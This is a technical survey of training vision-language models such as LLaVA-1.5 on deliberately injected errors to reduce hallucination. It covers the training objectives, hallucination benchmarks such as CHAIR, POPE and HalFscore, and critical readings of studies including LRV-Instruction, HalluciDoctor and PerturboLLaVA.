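# Training vision-language models on deliberately injected hallucinations: the effects of corrupted inputs and outputs

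## What it means to train on injected errors

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). Such models caption photographs and answer questions about them, but they have a persistent fault, called hallucination, of describing things the image does not show. Most attempts to reduce it use cleaner data, stronger image processing or a different way of choosing words. Since 2023, researchers have also tried injecting errors into training on purpose, either into the input images and text or into the answers the model learns from, hoping that the model will come to rely on the image.

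*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists errors in the training data among the causes of hallucination, so it is not obvious that training on injected errors should work. Whether an error does harm or good depends on where it appears and how the training objective uses it.

### How the model is built and trained

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connector maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and a pretrained language model generates the answer from them and the question. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses CLIP ViT-L/14 (a network trained to match images with captions) as its encoder, a single trainable matrix as its connector, and Vicuna as its language model. LLaVA-1.5, the starting point of many later experiments,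 has a two-layer network as its connector and takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The encoder divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so the language model receives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens along with the question's tokens (words or word fragments).

Training has two stages, which *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes for LLaVA. At first only the connector learns, from pairs of images and captions. Then the connector and the language model learn together from instruction data, in which each example holds an image, a question and a reference answer. The usual objective is the supervised next-token loss:

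$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the reference answer, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, $L$ the answer's length in tokens, and $\theta$ the trainable weights. The model assigns probability $p_\theta$ to the next token. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) writes out the answer probability for models of this type. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls as each reference token becomes more probable.

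### Hallucination and the language prior

Bai and colleagues sort hallucinations into three types: errors in an object's category (describing a bench where there is none), in its attributes (calling white blossoms pink) or in the relations between objects (saying people are "watching" someone when they have their backs to that person). Omissions are also errors, but studies of hallucination mostly leave them out, which causes problems for measurement.

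In the supervised loss, each token's probability depends on the image and the preceding text, but the formula doesn't fix how much each contributes. When the preceding text already predicts the next token well, the loss can be low even if the model makes little use of the image. The language model also has a language prior, which is a set of strong expectations about which words follow which, learned from a vast body of text. Bai and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a red banana, which a model may still call yellow.

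The best early evidence comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which compared the mistakes of captioning systems with those of two other models, one trained to predict objects from the image alone and one trained to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One captioner put a fork beside the broccoli on a plate that had no fork; the text-only model's top predictions for that word were fork, spoon and bowl. Across several stripped-down versions of one captioner, the more a version hallucinated, the more its errors resembled the text-only model's rather than the image model's. That is a correlation over a handful of small systems, but a later result on larger ones agrees with it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs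 with labels for 80 kinds of object. In four models, between 42 and 55 per cent of the hallucinated objects came from the ten most frequent kinds, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly across all 80.

Besides the prior, Bai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to weak encoders, connectors that lose fine detail, and attention to the image that weakens as an answer grows longer. Training on injected errors can teach a model to rely less on the prior, but it cannot restore detail that the encoder never passed on.

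### Where the error goes and what training does with it

The experiments differ in where researchers put the error and how the training objective uses it. Input corruption changes the image, its encoded features, or the text that the model reads. PerturboLLaVA, for example, places misleading text before the question. Output corruption changes the answer, as in POVID, which writes hallucinations into correct answers. The objective can then train the model to imitate the error, answer correctly despite it, or rank it below a better answer, or it can reward any answer that is correct. The same false sentence, such as "there is a sink under the window", can therefore make a model more or less likely to hallucinate, depending on the objective.

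Training with the supervised loss makes the model more likely to reproduce errors in the reference answer $y$. This already happens by accident. Bai and colleagues note that a language model that could not see the images wrote much of LLaVA's instruction data, and that LLaVA-1.5 improved when human-annotated answers were added. Deliberately putting hallucinations into the targets is therefore useful mainly when the goal is a model that hallucinates.

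Training has a different effect when the error is in the image $v$ or the text input $x$ and the answer $y$ stays correct. Suppose the text before the question says that the banana is yellow, but the reference answer is "red". The model then lowers its loss by giving that text less weight and the image more. Corrupting the image is less reliable. If the corruption hides something that the reference answer still mentions, the model can lower its loss only by guessing from context, which is the behavior the training was meant to stop. The effect therefore depends on how much of the image is damaged and whether the answer can still be recovered from what remains.

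Ranking needs pairs of answers. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same question, without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out, begins with a model that should earn a high reward $r$ while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such model is

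$$\pi^*(y \mid v,x) = \frac{1}{Z(v,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(v,x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one and $\beta$ is a positive number; the larger it is, the closer the model stays to the reference. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The usual model of preferences takes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ to be $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $r_w$, $r_l$ the rewards of the two answers. Since $Z$ is the same for both, it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

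$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w \mid v) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l \mid v)\big)$$

where $\Delta(y \mid v)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both given the image $v$ and the question. Training minimises the average over all pairs. At the outset $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are normally identical, the bracket is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

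This formula depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one loses more. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of an answer as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If two answers agree word for word until an injected error, the factors for the shared opening cancel, and the training signal begins at the first changed token. When the error is a single swapped noun in a good caption, most of the signal should fall on that noun and the later words that depend on it. Two captions written separately also differ in length and style, and the model can learn those differences instead.

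Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has no reference answer to copy. It is a reinforcement learning method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. The model samples a group of $G$ answers, or rollouts, to one question, and a checker gives each a reward $R_i$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of rollout $i$ as

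$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. With four rollouts and one right answer, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right rollout more probable and those of the others less so. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

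If all four rollouts for a question are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out. Corrupting the input for some of the rollouts could restore the variation, but it could also just add failures that the model learns nothing useful from. A reward based only on the final answer also gives full marks to a rollout that invents an object in its reasoning but still reaches the right answer.

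All of these methods change the model's weights. A separate group of methods perturbs the input only when the model answers. Visual contrastive decoding, for example, runs a trained model on the image and on a distorted copy, then lowers the scores of words that remain probable when the image is degraded. The aim is similar, but the weights stay the same and every answer needs the extra pass. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) belongs to the wider family of decoding methods, whose results do not show what training on corrupted data does.

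### How the experiments measure hallucination

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the oldest of the common measures, CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower is better for both. The method considers only COCO's 80 object categories, matches words to them using a list of synonyms, and takes the true objects from both the image labels and human captions. The "s" stood for "sentence" when captions were one sentence long, but current work counts whole captions. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens.

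A photograph without a sink might be captioned "a woman in a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink". CHAIR recognises four objects in this caption (the woman counts as a person), and one of them is absent from the photograph, so CHAIR-i is 1/4. CHAIR-s counts the whole caption as hallucinated, as it would if three of the objects were absent.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The original COCO version has 500 images and six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most common kinds (popular), or from the kinds that most often appear with the objects in the image (adversarial). The adversarial questions test the prior most directly. InstructBLIP, the best model in the original test, scored 88.7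 per cent accuracy on random questions and 74.4 per cent on adversarial ones. Researchers still use the three subsets, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

The main POPE score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 can be misleadingly high for a useless model. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every adversarial question and still had an F1 of 66.7, with an accuracy of 50. Training that merely makes "no" more likely may also raise the score of a model that says "yes" too often.

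AMBER covers both kinds of task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object and wrote more than 14,000 yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. For free descriptions the benchmark reports four numbers:

| Measure | What it gives |
|---|---|
| CHAIR | share of mentioned objects that are absent, averaged over answers |
| Cover | share of the annotated objects that the answer mentions |
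| Hal | share of answers with at least one absent object |
| Cog | share of mentioned objects that are on a list of likely hallucinations for that image |

The AMBER Score is ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), where F1 is calculated on the yes-or-no questions. "No" is the positive class, so this F1 is not comparable with POPE's.

### Why shorter captions look better

In the kitchen example, a model that stops after the refrigerator scores zero on both forms of CHAIR because its caption is shorter, although its perception has not improved. If the photograph also shows a bowl and a chair, making five objects in total, the longer caption covers three of them and the shorter one covers two.

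CHAIR-s is especially sensitive to caption length. Suppose that one mention in ten is wrong, independently of the others. A caption with three objects then has a 27 per cent chance of containing an error, and a caption with ten objects has a 65 per cent chance. Under this assumption, CHAIR-i would stay at 10 per cent regardless of length. But Wang and colleagues found that most real errors occur in the middle and later parts of answers, so cutting off the end lowers CHAIR-i too.

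Li and colleagues found that a single model with fixed weights, LLaVA, hallucinated more when its captions were longer. When they asked for "a short caption", the average length was 64.3 and CHAIR-s was 32.7. When they asked for "a brief description", the average length was 90.7 and CHAIR-s was 62.7, while CHAIR-i rose from 10.5 to 18.8. The change in wording may itself have caused some of the increase. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the same answers at different points, and found that both Hal and Cover tended to rise with length. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues had found no clear link between hallucination and length, but their captions averaged about nine words.

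Comparisons between models have the same problem. On AMBER, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5) but a higher Hal (30.7 against 23.6). It also covered 67.1 per cent of the annotated objects, compared with 49.4 per cent for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V looks worse by Hal alone, even though it described more and made fewer errors per object. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports recall, the share of true objects that a caption mentions, alongside CHAIR. Training that shortens answers can lower CHAIR without improving perception, so a lower score is convincing evidence of better perception only if recall or Cover holds steady.

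## False answers and false questions in instruction data

In 2023 and 2024, researchers studied instruction data with false statements in the reference answers, which the model imitates, or in the questions, where the reference answers correct them. Later experiments have changed the interpretation of the results.

### False answers that the model imitates

Instruction data contained many false answers before anyone injected them on purpose. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used an object detector and an image-text matching model to check LLaVA's 158,000 training examples, and estimated that 28.1 per cent of sentences contained an absent object, 36.0 per cent a wrong relation and 33.7 per cent a wrong attribute. Training on this data still raised the score of MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, from 849 to 1,149 on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about perception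 and reasoning. But the model also hallucinated more, particularly about objects.

To clean the data, Yu and colleagues split each answer into separate claims about objects, attributes and relations, and had ChatGPT turn every claim into a question. Three vision-language models answered each question from the image. If their answers' average agreement with the original claim scored below 0.5, ChatGPT deleted the claim and repaired the sentence. In the cleaned data, called LLaVA+, only 8.3 per cent of sentences mentioned an absent object, and answers were about 9 per cent shorter.

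A second step added new examples. Cars and roads often appear together, so a model may report a car whenever it sees a road. Yu and colleagues therefore inserted commonly hallucinated objects into images of scenes where those objects seldom occur, and added a sentence saying that the object was there. They picked the scenes by a score that, in the usual case, simplifies to

$$S_i = \frac{m_i}{\max(n_i, 1)}$$

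where $n_i$ is how often the hallucinated object appears with object $i$, and $m_i$ is how often its most frequent companion does. If the hallucinated object is a car and its companion a road, the score is high for things that are common beside roads but rare beside cars. The new sentences are true of the edited images, so the resulting dataset, LLaVA++, contains no deliberate falsehood.

*HalluciDoctor* reports a relative reduction in hallucination of 44.6 per cent. This matches the fall in the sum of six scores for MiniGPT-4, which are the rates of wrong objects, relations and attributes, each calculated over mentions and over sentences. The sum is 130.4 after training on the original LLaVA data, 82.5 with LLaVA+, which is only cleaned, and 72.2 with LLaVA++, which also has inserted objects. Cleaning alone therefore gives a fall of 36.7 per cent, and the inserted objects provide the rest.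 The sum is hard to interpret because the six rates overlap. The share of sentences that mention an object absent from the image is easier to read, and it fell from 35.0 per cent to 19.6 with cleaning and 16.6 with both steps. The models wrote captions of similar length, so brevity probably does not explain the gain.

Cleaning changes the wording and length of the data as well as its accuracy, so it gives indirect evidence about the effect of false answers. In a workshop paper, *The Effect of Data Corruption on Multimodal Long Form Responses*, Kaplan, Roger and colleagues (2024) corrupted the data instead. They took 213,000 long captions, masked each word with a probability of one half, and had Gemini, Google's language model, fill the gaps without any information about the image. One caption described a woman in a wheat field with a laptop on her lap. In Gemini's version, she is reading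 a book while resting her feet on a keyboard. The keyboard remained because that word had not been masked. Gemini's words fitted the surrounding text, so its errors are the kind that a language prior produces, and a model that imitates them learns to follow such a prior.

Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model on 1.23 million examples of other tasks, such as short captions and questions about images and documents. They then fine-tuned it on the long captions alone, varying the number of corrupted captions between runs. They report that corrupting only a small portion of the long captions significantly impaired long-form tasks but left visual question answering and multiple choice relatively intact. For one photograph, the model trained on clean captions described a dog lying on a bed, while the one trained on corrupted captions added a black cat with its eyes closed, a rug, a curtain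 and an open window.

Performance on the short-answer tasks may have held up because their data was not corrupted. Only the long captions contained injected errors, and the model had already trained on the short-answer tasks in the earlier stage. The result therefore does not show that long answers are more fragile than short ones.

Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, tested this more directly. They followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with a newer language model (LLaMA-3.1-8B) and 100,000 instruction examples, and used GPT-4o to write false answers for up to 60 per cent of the data. In separate runs, they kept one task format clean, either short answers, multiple choice or conversation. The model did about as well on the clean format as after entirely clean training, even when most of the data was false. The formats call for the same kind of visual knowledge, so the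 false answers had not destroyed the model's perception. This supports the second reading of the earlier study, although long answers may also be more fragile.

False answers lowered scores much more than removing those examples did. The average score over 11 benchmarks was 61.7 after training on clean data and 39.1 when 60 per cent of the answers were false. When Gou and colleagues dropped the false examples and trained on the remaining 40,000, the average was 59.3.

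Most of the damage was also reversible. Gou and colleagues estimated each weight's influence on the loss by multiplying the weight by its gradient. They then disabled the weights that had a strong influence on corrupted examples but not on clean ones. Disabling 1.4 per cent of the model's weights raised the average from 39.1 to 57.1. Further training on clean data also worked, and as few as 20,000 examples improved every corrupted model.

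Gou and colleagues found that all but the smallest model were more accurate at judging whether a given answer to a question was correct after training on corrupted data than after training on clean data. They suggest that the models learn what false answers look like, even though nothing in the data marks them as false. Training on false answers therefore seems to teach models a habit of answering falsely in a particular format more than it teaches them false information about images. However, only one of the 11 benchmarks, POPE, specifically tests object hallucination, so the averages are weak evidence that long captions recover equally well.

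### False questions that the answer corrects

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) put false information in the questions. Vision-language models of the time tended to answer "yes" whatever the question assumed, which Liu and colleagues attributed to training data whose instructions always matched the image. Their dataset, LRV-Instruction, has 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task, including both positive instructions, which match the image, and negative ones, which do not.

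GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers without seeing any images. For most of them it worked from Visual Genome's human-written descriptions and locations of about 21 regions per image. It wrote three kinds of negative instruction. The first mentions something that is not in the picture, such as a hot-air balloon. The second gives a real object a wrong attribute, such as the wrong clothes on a woman. The third changes a fact in a caption, such as a name, a date or an event. The reference answer corrects the falsehood, whereas in PerturboLLaVA the answer does not mention the misleading text.

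Liu and colleagues limited the answers in LRV-Instruction, a dataset meant to reduce hallucination, to 30 words so that GPT-4 would have little room to invent details. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged only 85 per cent of the answers acceptable, so the dataset still contained some unintended output corruption.

To score open-ended answers, Liu and colleagues introduced GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation). GPT-4 receives the region descriptions in place of the image, along with the instruction and the model's answer, and rates the answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for relevancy. On 1,000 test examples, training on LRV-Instruction raised the accuracy score of mPLUG-Owl, another early vision-language model, from 4.84 to 6.58, and its relevancy score from 6.35 to 8.46. The accuracy scores for negative instructions show where the gains came from:

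| Negative instruction | mPLUG-Owl | After LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 4.20 | 8.90 |
| Real object, wrong attribute | 2.46 | 6.50 |
| Changed fact | 2.57 | 6.25 |

Wrong attributes remained harder to detect than absent objects. For example, it is easier to notice that an image has no balloon than to check the color of someone's trousers. Liu and colleagues suggest that better detection of wrong attributes will require a stronger vision encoder.

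Three human experts also preferred the retrained model, but GAVIE has obvious weaknesses. GPT-4 both wrote the training data and scores the answers, and the test examples come from the same dataset as the training data. The scores also vary between repeated evaluations, with standard deviations between 0.65 and 2.46 depending on the model.

POPE is a more independent test. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 52 to 86 per cent on random questions, but only from 60 to 65 on adversarial ones. The original model's score on random questions, with an F1 of 68, is close to what a model would get by always answering "yes". Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning that "no" is a possible answer, and less of it from resisting the language prior better. However, accuracy on MME rose from 55 to 78 per cent for questions whose answer is "no" and from 62 to 69 for those whose answer is "yes",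 so the model did not simply switch to "no".

### Why the position of the falsehood matters

The supervised loss covers only the tokens of the reference answer, so training on an answer that contains a false statement makes the model more likely to generate that statement. If the false statement is in the question and the answer denies it, training makes the model more likely to generate the denial.

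Denial alone does not make a model look at the image, because it could learn to deny everything. Suppose that a share $q$ of yes-or-no questions is negative and that the wording gives no clue which ones are. The lowest average loss available to a model that ignores the image is

$$H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

This is zero when the questions are all positive or all negative, since the model can always give the same answer. It is 0.64 when a third of them are negative and 0.69 when half are. The model can get below this value only by using the image, so using the image helps most when the data is balanced.

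Liu and colleagues varied the ratio and measured yes-or-no accuracy on positive and negative instructions separately. With only positive examples in training, accuracy on negative instructions was below 10 per cent. The other mixtures gave these results:

| Positive : negative in training | Accuracy on positive | Accuracy on negative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 95% | 50–60% |
| 1 : 1 | 92% | 80–90% |
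| 1 : 2 | 87% | 80–90% |
| negative only | 10% | over 90% |

The results at both extremes fit the explanation. A model trained only on negative examples rejected nearly everything, including what was true. Liu and colleagues conclude that a balanced ratio is best for both sets, but each set scores higher at some other ratio, so the balanced one is a compromise. Moving from 2:1 to 1:1 lowered the score on positive instructions by three points and raised it on negative ones by more than twenty, which is worthwhile for a model that starts out saying "yes" too often.

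The calculation assumes that a question's text does not reveal the answer. GPT-4 wrote the negative instructions to be misleading, but some may be implausible enough to reject without looking at the image. A model could learn to reject those questions and still follow the prior when a false question sounds plausible. The small gain on POPE's adversarial questions is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

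False questions remain a research problem. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) found that the internal mechanisms behind prompt-induced hallucinations differ between models. A training mixture that worked for mPLUG-Owl in 2023 may therefore need adjusting for a newer model.

Free description is a harder test for this kind of training, because a request to describe an image contains no claim to correct. Yu and colleagues compared LRV-Instruction with the original LLaVA data on detailed captions. For MiniGPT-4, the sum of the six hallucination scores was 105.1 with LRV-Instruction, 19 per cent lower than the 130.4 with LLaVA's data. For mPLUG-Owl, the sums were 125.3 and 124.6, so there was no improvement. In a separate evaluation by GPT-4, LRV-Instruction reduced MiniGPT-4's errors but made its descriptions less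 varied. Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their result is plausible because LRV-Instruction limits answers to 30 words. Zheng (2025) reports in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that remedies that involve no training also commonly emphasise short answers.

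## Misleading text placed before the question: PerturboLLaVA

*PerturboLLaVA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places misleading text before an ordinary question, whereas LRV-Instruction put the false information in the question itself. The model has to learn to ignore this text when it answers.

### How the method works

Chen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a green banana, which a model may call yellow because of its language prior. During training, a sentence such as "As bananas ripen, their color gradually turns yellow" precedes the question about the banana's color. The sentence is true of bananas in general but misleading for this photograph, and the reference answer remains correct.

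GPT-4o wrote the misleading text. It received the image, the question and the correct answer, with instructions to write something plausible and confident that leads away from the answer without revealing it. A second request was to check the text and make it denser. For a picture of a dog on a motorcycle and a question about who is sitting on it, the text explains that motorcycles are designed for human riders. For a picture of a kiteboarder, it describes surfing at length. Most of these statements are true and mislead only because they don't fit the picture. The instructions to GPT-4o also included bolder examples, such as a hint that a beach with palm trees might be a desert.

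The misleading text goes after the image and before the first question. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data consists of conversations with several questions, so the text stays in the input for all of them. The loss covers only the answers, so the model never learns to write the misleading text. In the default version, a sentence before the text warns that incorrect guidance follows, and a sentence after it tells the model to ignore the guidance and look at the image. *PerturboLLaVA* used many wordings of these warnings, chosen at random, to keep the model from overfitting to one phrase.

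Chen and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on its original data, with 558,000 examples for the connector and 665,000 for instruction tuning. They added misleading text to 160,000 question-answering samples, about 24 per cent of the instruction data. They did not test other proportions. The images, questions and answers stayed the same, so the added text is the only intended difference from the baseline.

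Training time rose from 264 to 281 minutes and average memory use from 62.3 to 63.8 gigabytes. These figures exclude the GPT-4o requests needed to write the text, which would total about 320,000 at two per sample.

The trained model receives no misleading text when it describes an image in the tests, so the training can help there only if learning to disregard a paragraph before the question carries over to other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues argue that a model's own earlier words can mislead it in a similar way, since mentioning a fork in a caption makes the model likely to mention a knife whether or not the picture shows one. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* that models rely more on their own text as it gets longer.

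### The Bayesian argument

Misleading text should affect training because it can raise the supervised loss. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.7 when it sees only the image and the question. The loss on that word is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the sentence about ripening lowers the probability to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61, and training more strongly corrects whatever made the model follow the sentence. The appendix of *PerturboLLaVA* draws the related conclusion that the best misleading text is the text that most changes the predictions of the language model alone.

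Chen and colleagues also offer a formal argument, which they take from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Let $y_k$ be the next token and $v$ the image. Split the preceding text into a part $a$, which carries the language prior, and a part $b$, which is free of it. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y_k \mid a,b,v) = \frac{p(y_k \mid b,v)\; p(a \mid y_k,b,v)}{p(a \mid b,v)}$$

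Now assume that $a$ and $b$ are independent once the next token and the image are known, so that $p(a \mid y_k,b,v) = p(a \mid y_k,v)$. Applying Bayes' theorem again and dropping the factors that don't depend on $y_k$ leaves

$$p(y_k \mid a,b,v) \;\propto\; p(y_k \mid b,v)\,\frac{p(y_k \mid a,v)}{p(y_k \mid v)}$$

The first factor is the prediction of an ideal model without the language prior. Chen and colleagues treat $p(y_k \mid a,v)$ as the influence of the misleading text, which they say depends only on the language model and stays fixed during training. They write the denominator as $p(y_k)$ and ignore it, arguing that it hardly matters in a sufficiently uniform dataset. Training can then improve the prediction only by improving the first factor.

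The independence assumption is hard to defend. GPT-4o wrote each misleading text for a particular question, so the text and the question remain related even when the image and the answer are known. A question about the number of bananas would have led to a different text than a question about their color. In a caption, $a$ and $b$ are also both drawn from the same preceding words, and the method does not separate them.

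The other steps are also doubtful. Dropping the image from the denominator assumes that the image gives no information about the next token, but a photograph of a banana makes the word "banana" much more likely. The language model isn't fixed either, because its weights change throughout instruction tuning.

Clark and colleagues had a better basis for the derivation because they trained two models. They first trained a "bias-only" model to learn the shortcut, then froze it. They multiplied its predictions by those of a second model while training the second, and used only the second for testing. PerturboLLaVA trains a single network, and its loss does not assign the prior to one factor and the image to the other.

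Clark and colleagues warn that the independence assumption will often be too strong, even with two models, and they tested what happens when it fails. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a hint token that usually indicated the correct answer, and a second token that indicated whether the hint was reliable. The bias-only model received only the hint. When the second token marked the hint as random, the main model gave the hinted answer an average probability of 22.5 per cent, although an unbiased model would have given it 33 per cent. The main model had learned to lower the probability of the hinted answer to offset the bias-only model's prediction.

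PerturboLLaVA allows a similar shortcut for a different reason. GPT-4o's text always leads away from the right answer, so a model can lower its loss by making whatever the text suggests less likely, without looking more closely at the image. Mixing in some accurate text would have removed this shortcut. The derivation is therefore best read as motivation for the method, with the experiments providing the evidence for it.

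### How HalFscore measures captions

Chen and colleagues introduced a new measure, HalFscore, because CHAIR covers only objects and gives no credit for completeness. It compares a model's caption with a detailed human description of the same image, for 1,000 images from the Densely Captioned Images dataset. GPT-4o breaks both texts into triplets such as (clock, on, wall) or (mirror, is, pink) and joins these into a graph, with things as nodes and relations as edges. It then compares the two graphs and lists the concepts that the caption invented and those that it left out:

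$$\text{Precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{hallucinated concepts}}{\text{concepts in the caption}} \qquad \text{Recall} = 1 - \frac{\text{omitted concepts}}{\text{concepts in the human description}}$$

$$\text{HalFscore} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, so a model can't get a good score by mentioning only the two or three things it is sure of.

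In practice, precision measures how much of a caption matches the human description, which is slightly different from how much of it is true. The instructions to GPT-4o define a hallucination as anything that has no match in that description. In one worked example, a caption loses points for a child in a pink jacket because the description doesn't mention one. A caption would lose just as many points for a true detail that the annotators left out, so a model may gain precision by writing plainer captions, without perceiving images any better.

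Chen and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of four models and reported correlations of 0.81 for precision and 0.78 for recall. They derived one human score per model, so these correlations appear to use only four data points.

### Comparison with RLAIF-V, OPERA and VCD

The comparison covers three other remedies, all applied to LLaVA-1.5. RLAIF-V trains on preferences from another model, here the much larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B. OPERA corrects abnormal attention patterns while the model generates its answer, and VCD is visual contrastive decoding. MMBench tests general ability.

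| | Precision | Recall | HalFscore | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.3 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 15.0 | 67.3 |
| VCD | 58.8 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 | 66.2 |
| OPERA | 58.6 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 14.2 | 67.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 57.7 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 18.1 | 4.7 | 63.7 |
| PerturboLLaVA | 59.5 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 36.1 | 10.4 | 68.9 |
| PerturboLLaVA with OPERA | 60.2 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 33.1 | 10.1 | 68.9 |

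*PerturboLLaVA* reports a HalFscore gain of 2.4 points over the baseline, but the scores it lists, 49.2 and 52.2, differ by 3.0. Almost all of the gain comes from precision, which rose by 6.2 points while recall rose by 0.7. Fewer invented objects account for 2.8 of the 6.2 points, and fewer wrong attributes and relations for 1.7 each.

All four remedies score between 51.9 and 52.2 on HalFscore. Chen and colleagues don't report variation between training runs, so PerturboLLaVA's lead of 0.2 or 0.3 points means little. The methods differ much more clearly on CHAIR. PerturboLLaVA is well ahead of OPERA and VCD, though Chen and colleagues had to reimplement VCD to match their decoding settings. RLAIF-V does far better still, with half of PerturboLLaVA's CHAIR-s and the highest recall of the four, but its MMBench score is 3.6 points below the baseline.

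Of the four, only PerturboLLaVA clearly improves on the baseline in both CHAIR and MMBench. It also adds no computation to each answer, whereas Chen and colleagues report that VCD takes twice as much computation as ordinary decoding and OPERA two to five times as much. The last row shows that training and decoding remedies can work together.

### Fewer warnings and shorter captions

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the perturbation by removing the warnings around the misleading text. A "stronger" perturbation has less warning, rather than longer or more misleading text. One version keeps only a request to examine the image, and another has no guidance. A third replaces GPT-4o's text with random passages from a text dataset and tells the model to ignore them.

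| | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Caption length | Recall | HallusionBench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.2 | 15.0 | 100 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
| Full warning | 36.1 | 10.4 | 89 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 68.9 |
| Request to examine the image | 33.6 | 10.2 | 82 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 67.8 |
| No warning | 32.3 | 10.6 | 78 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| Random text, with warning | 52.4 | 15.0 | 99 | 45.6 | 49.0 | 67.4 |

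Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger perturbation reduces hallucination further but shortens captions and weakens general ability. Their figures support these drawbacks more clearly than the reduction in hallucination. As the warnings disappear, CHAIR-s falls from 36.1 to 32.3, but HalFscore slips from 52.2 to 52.0 and CHAIR-i hardly moves, meaning that a mentioned object is about as likely to be wrong as before.

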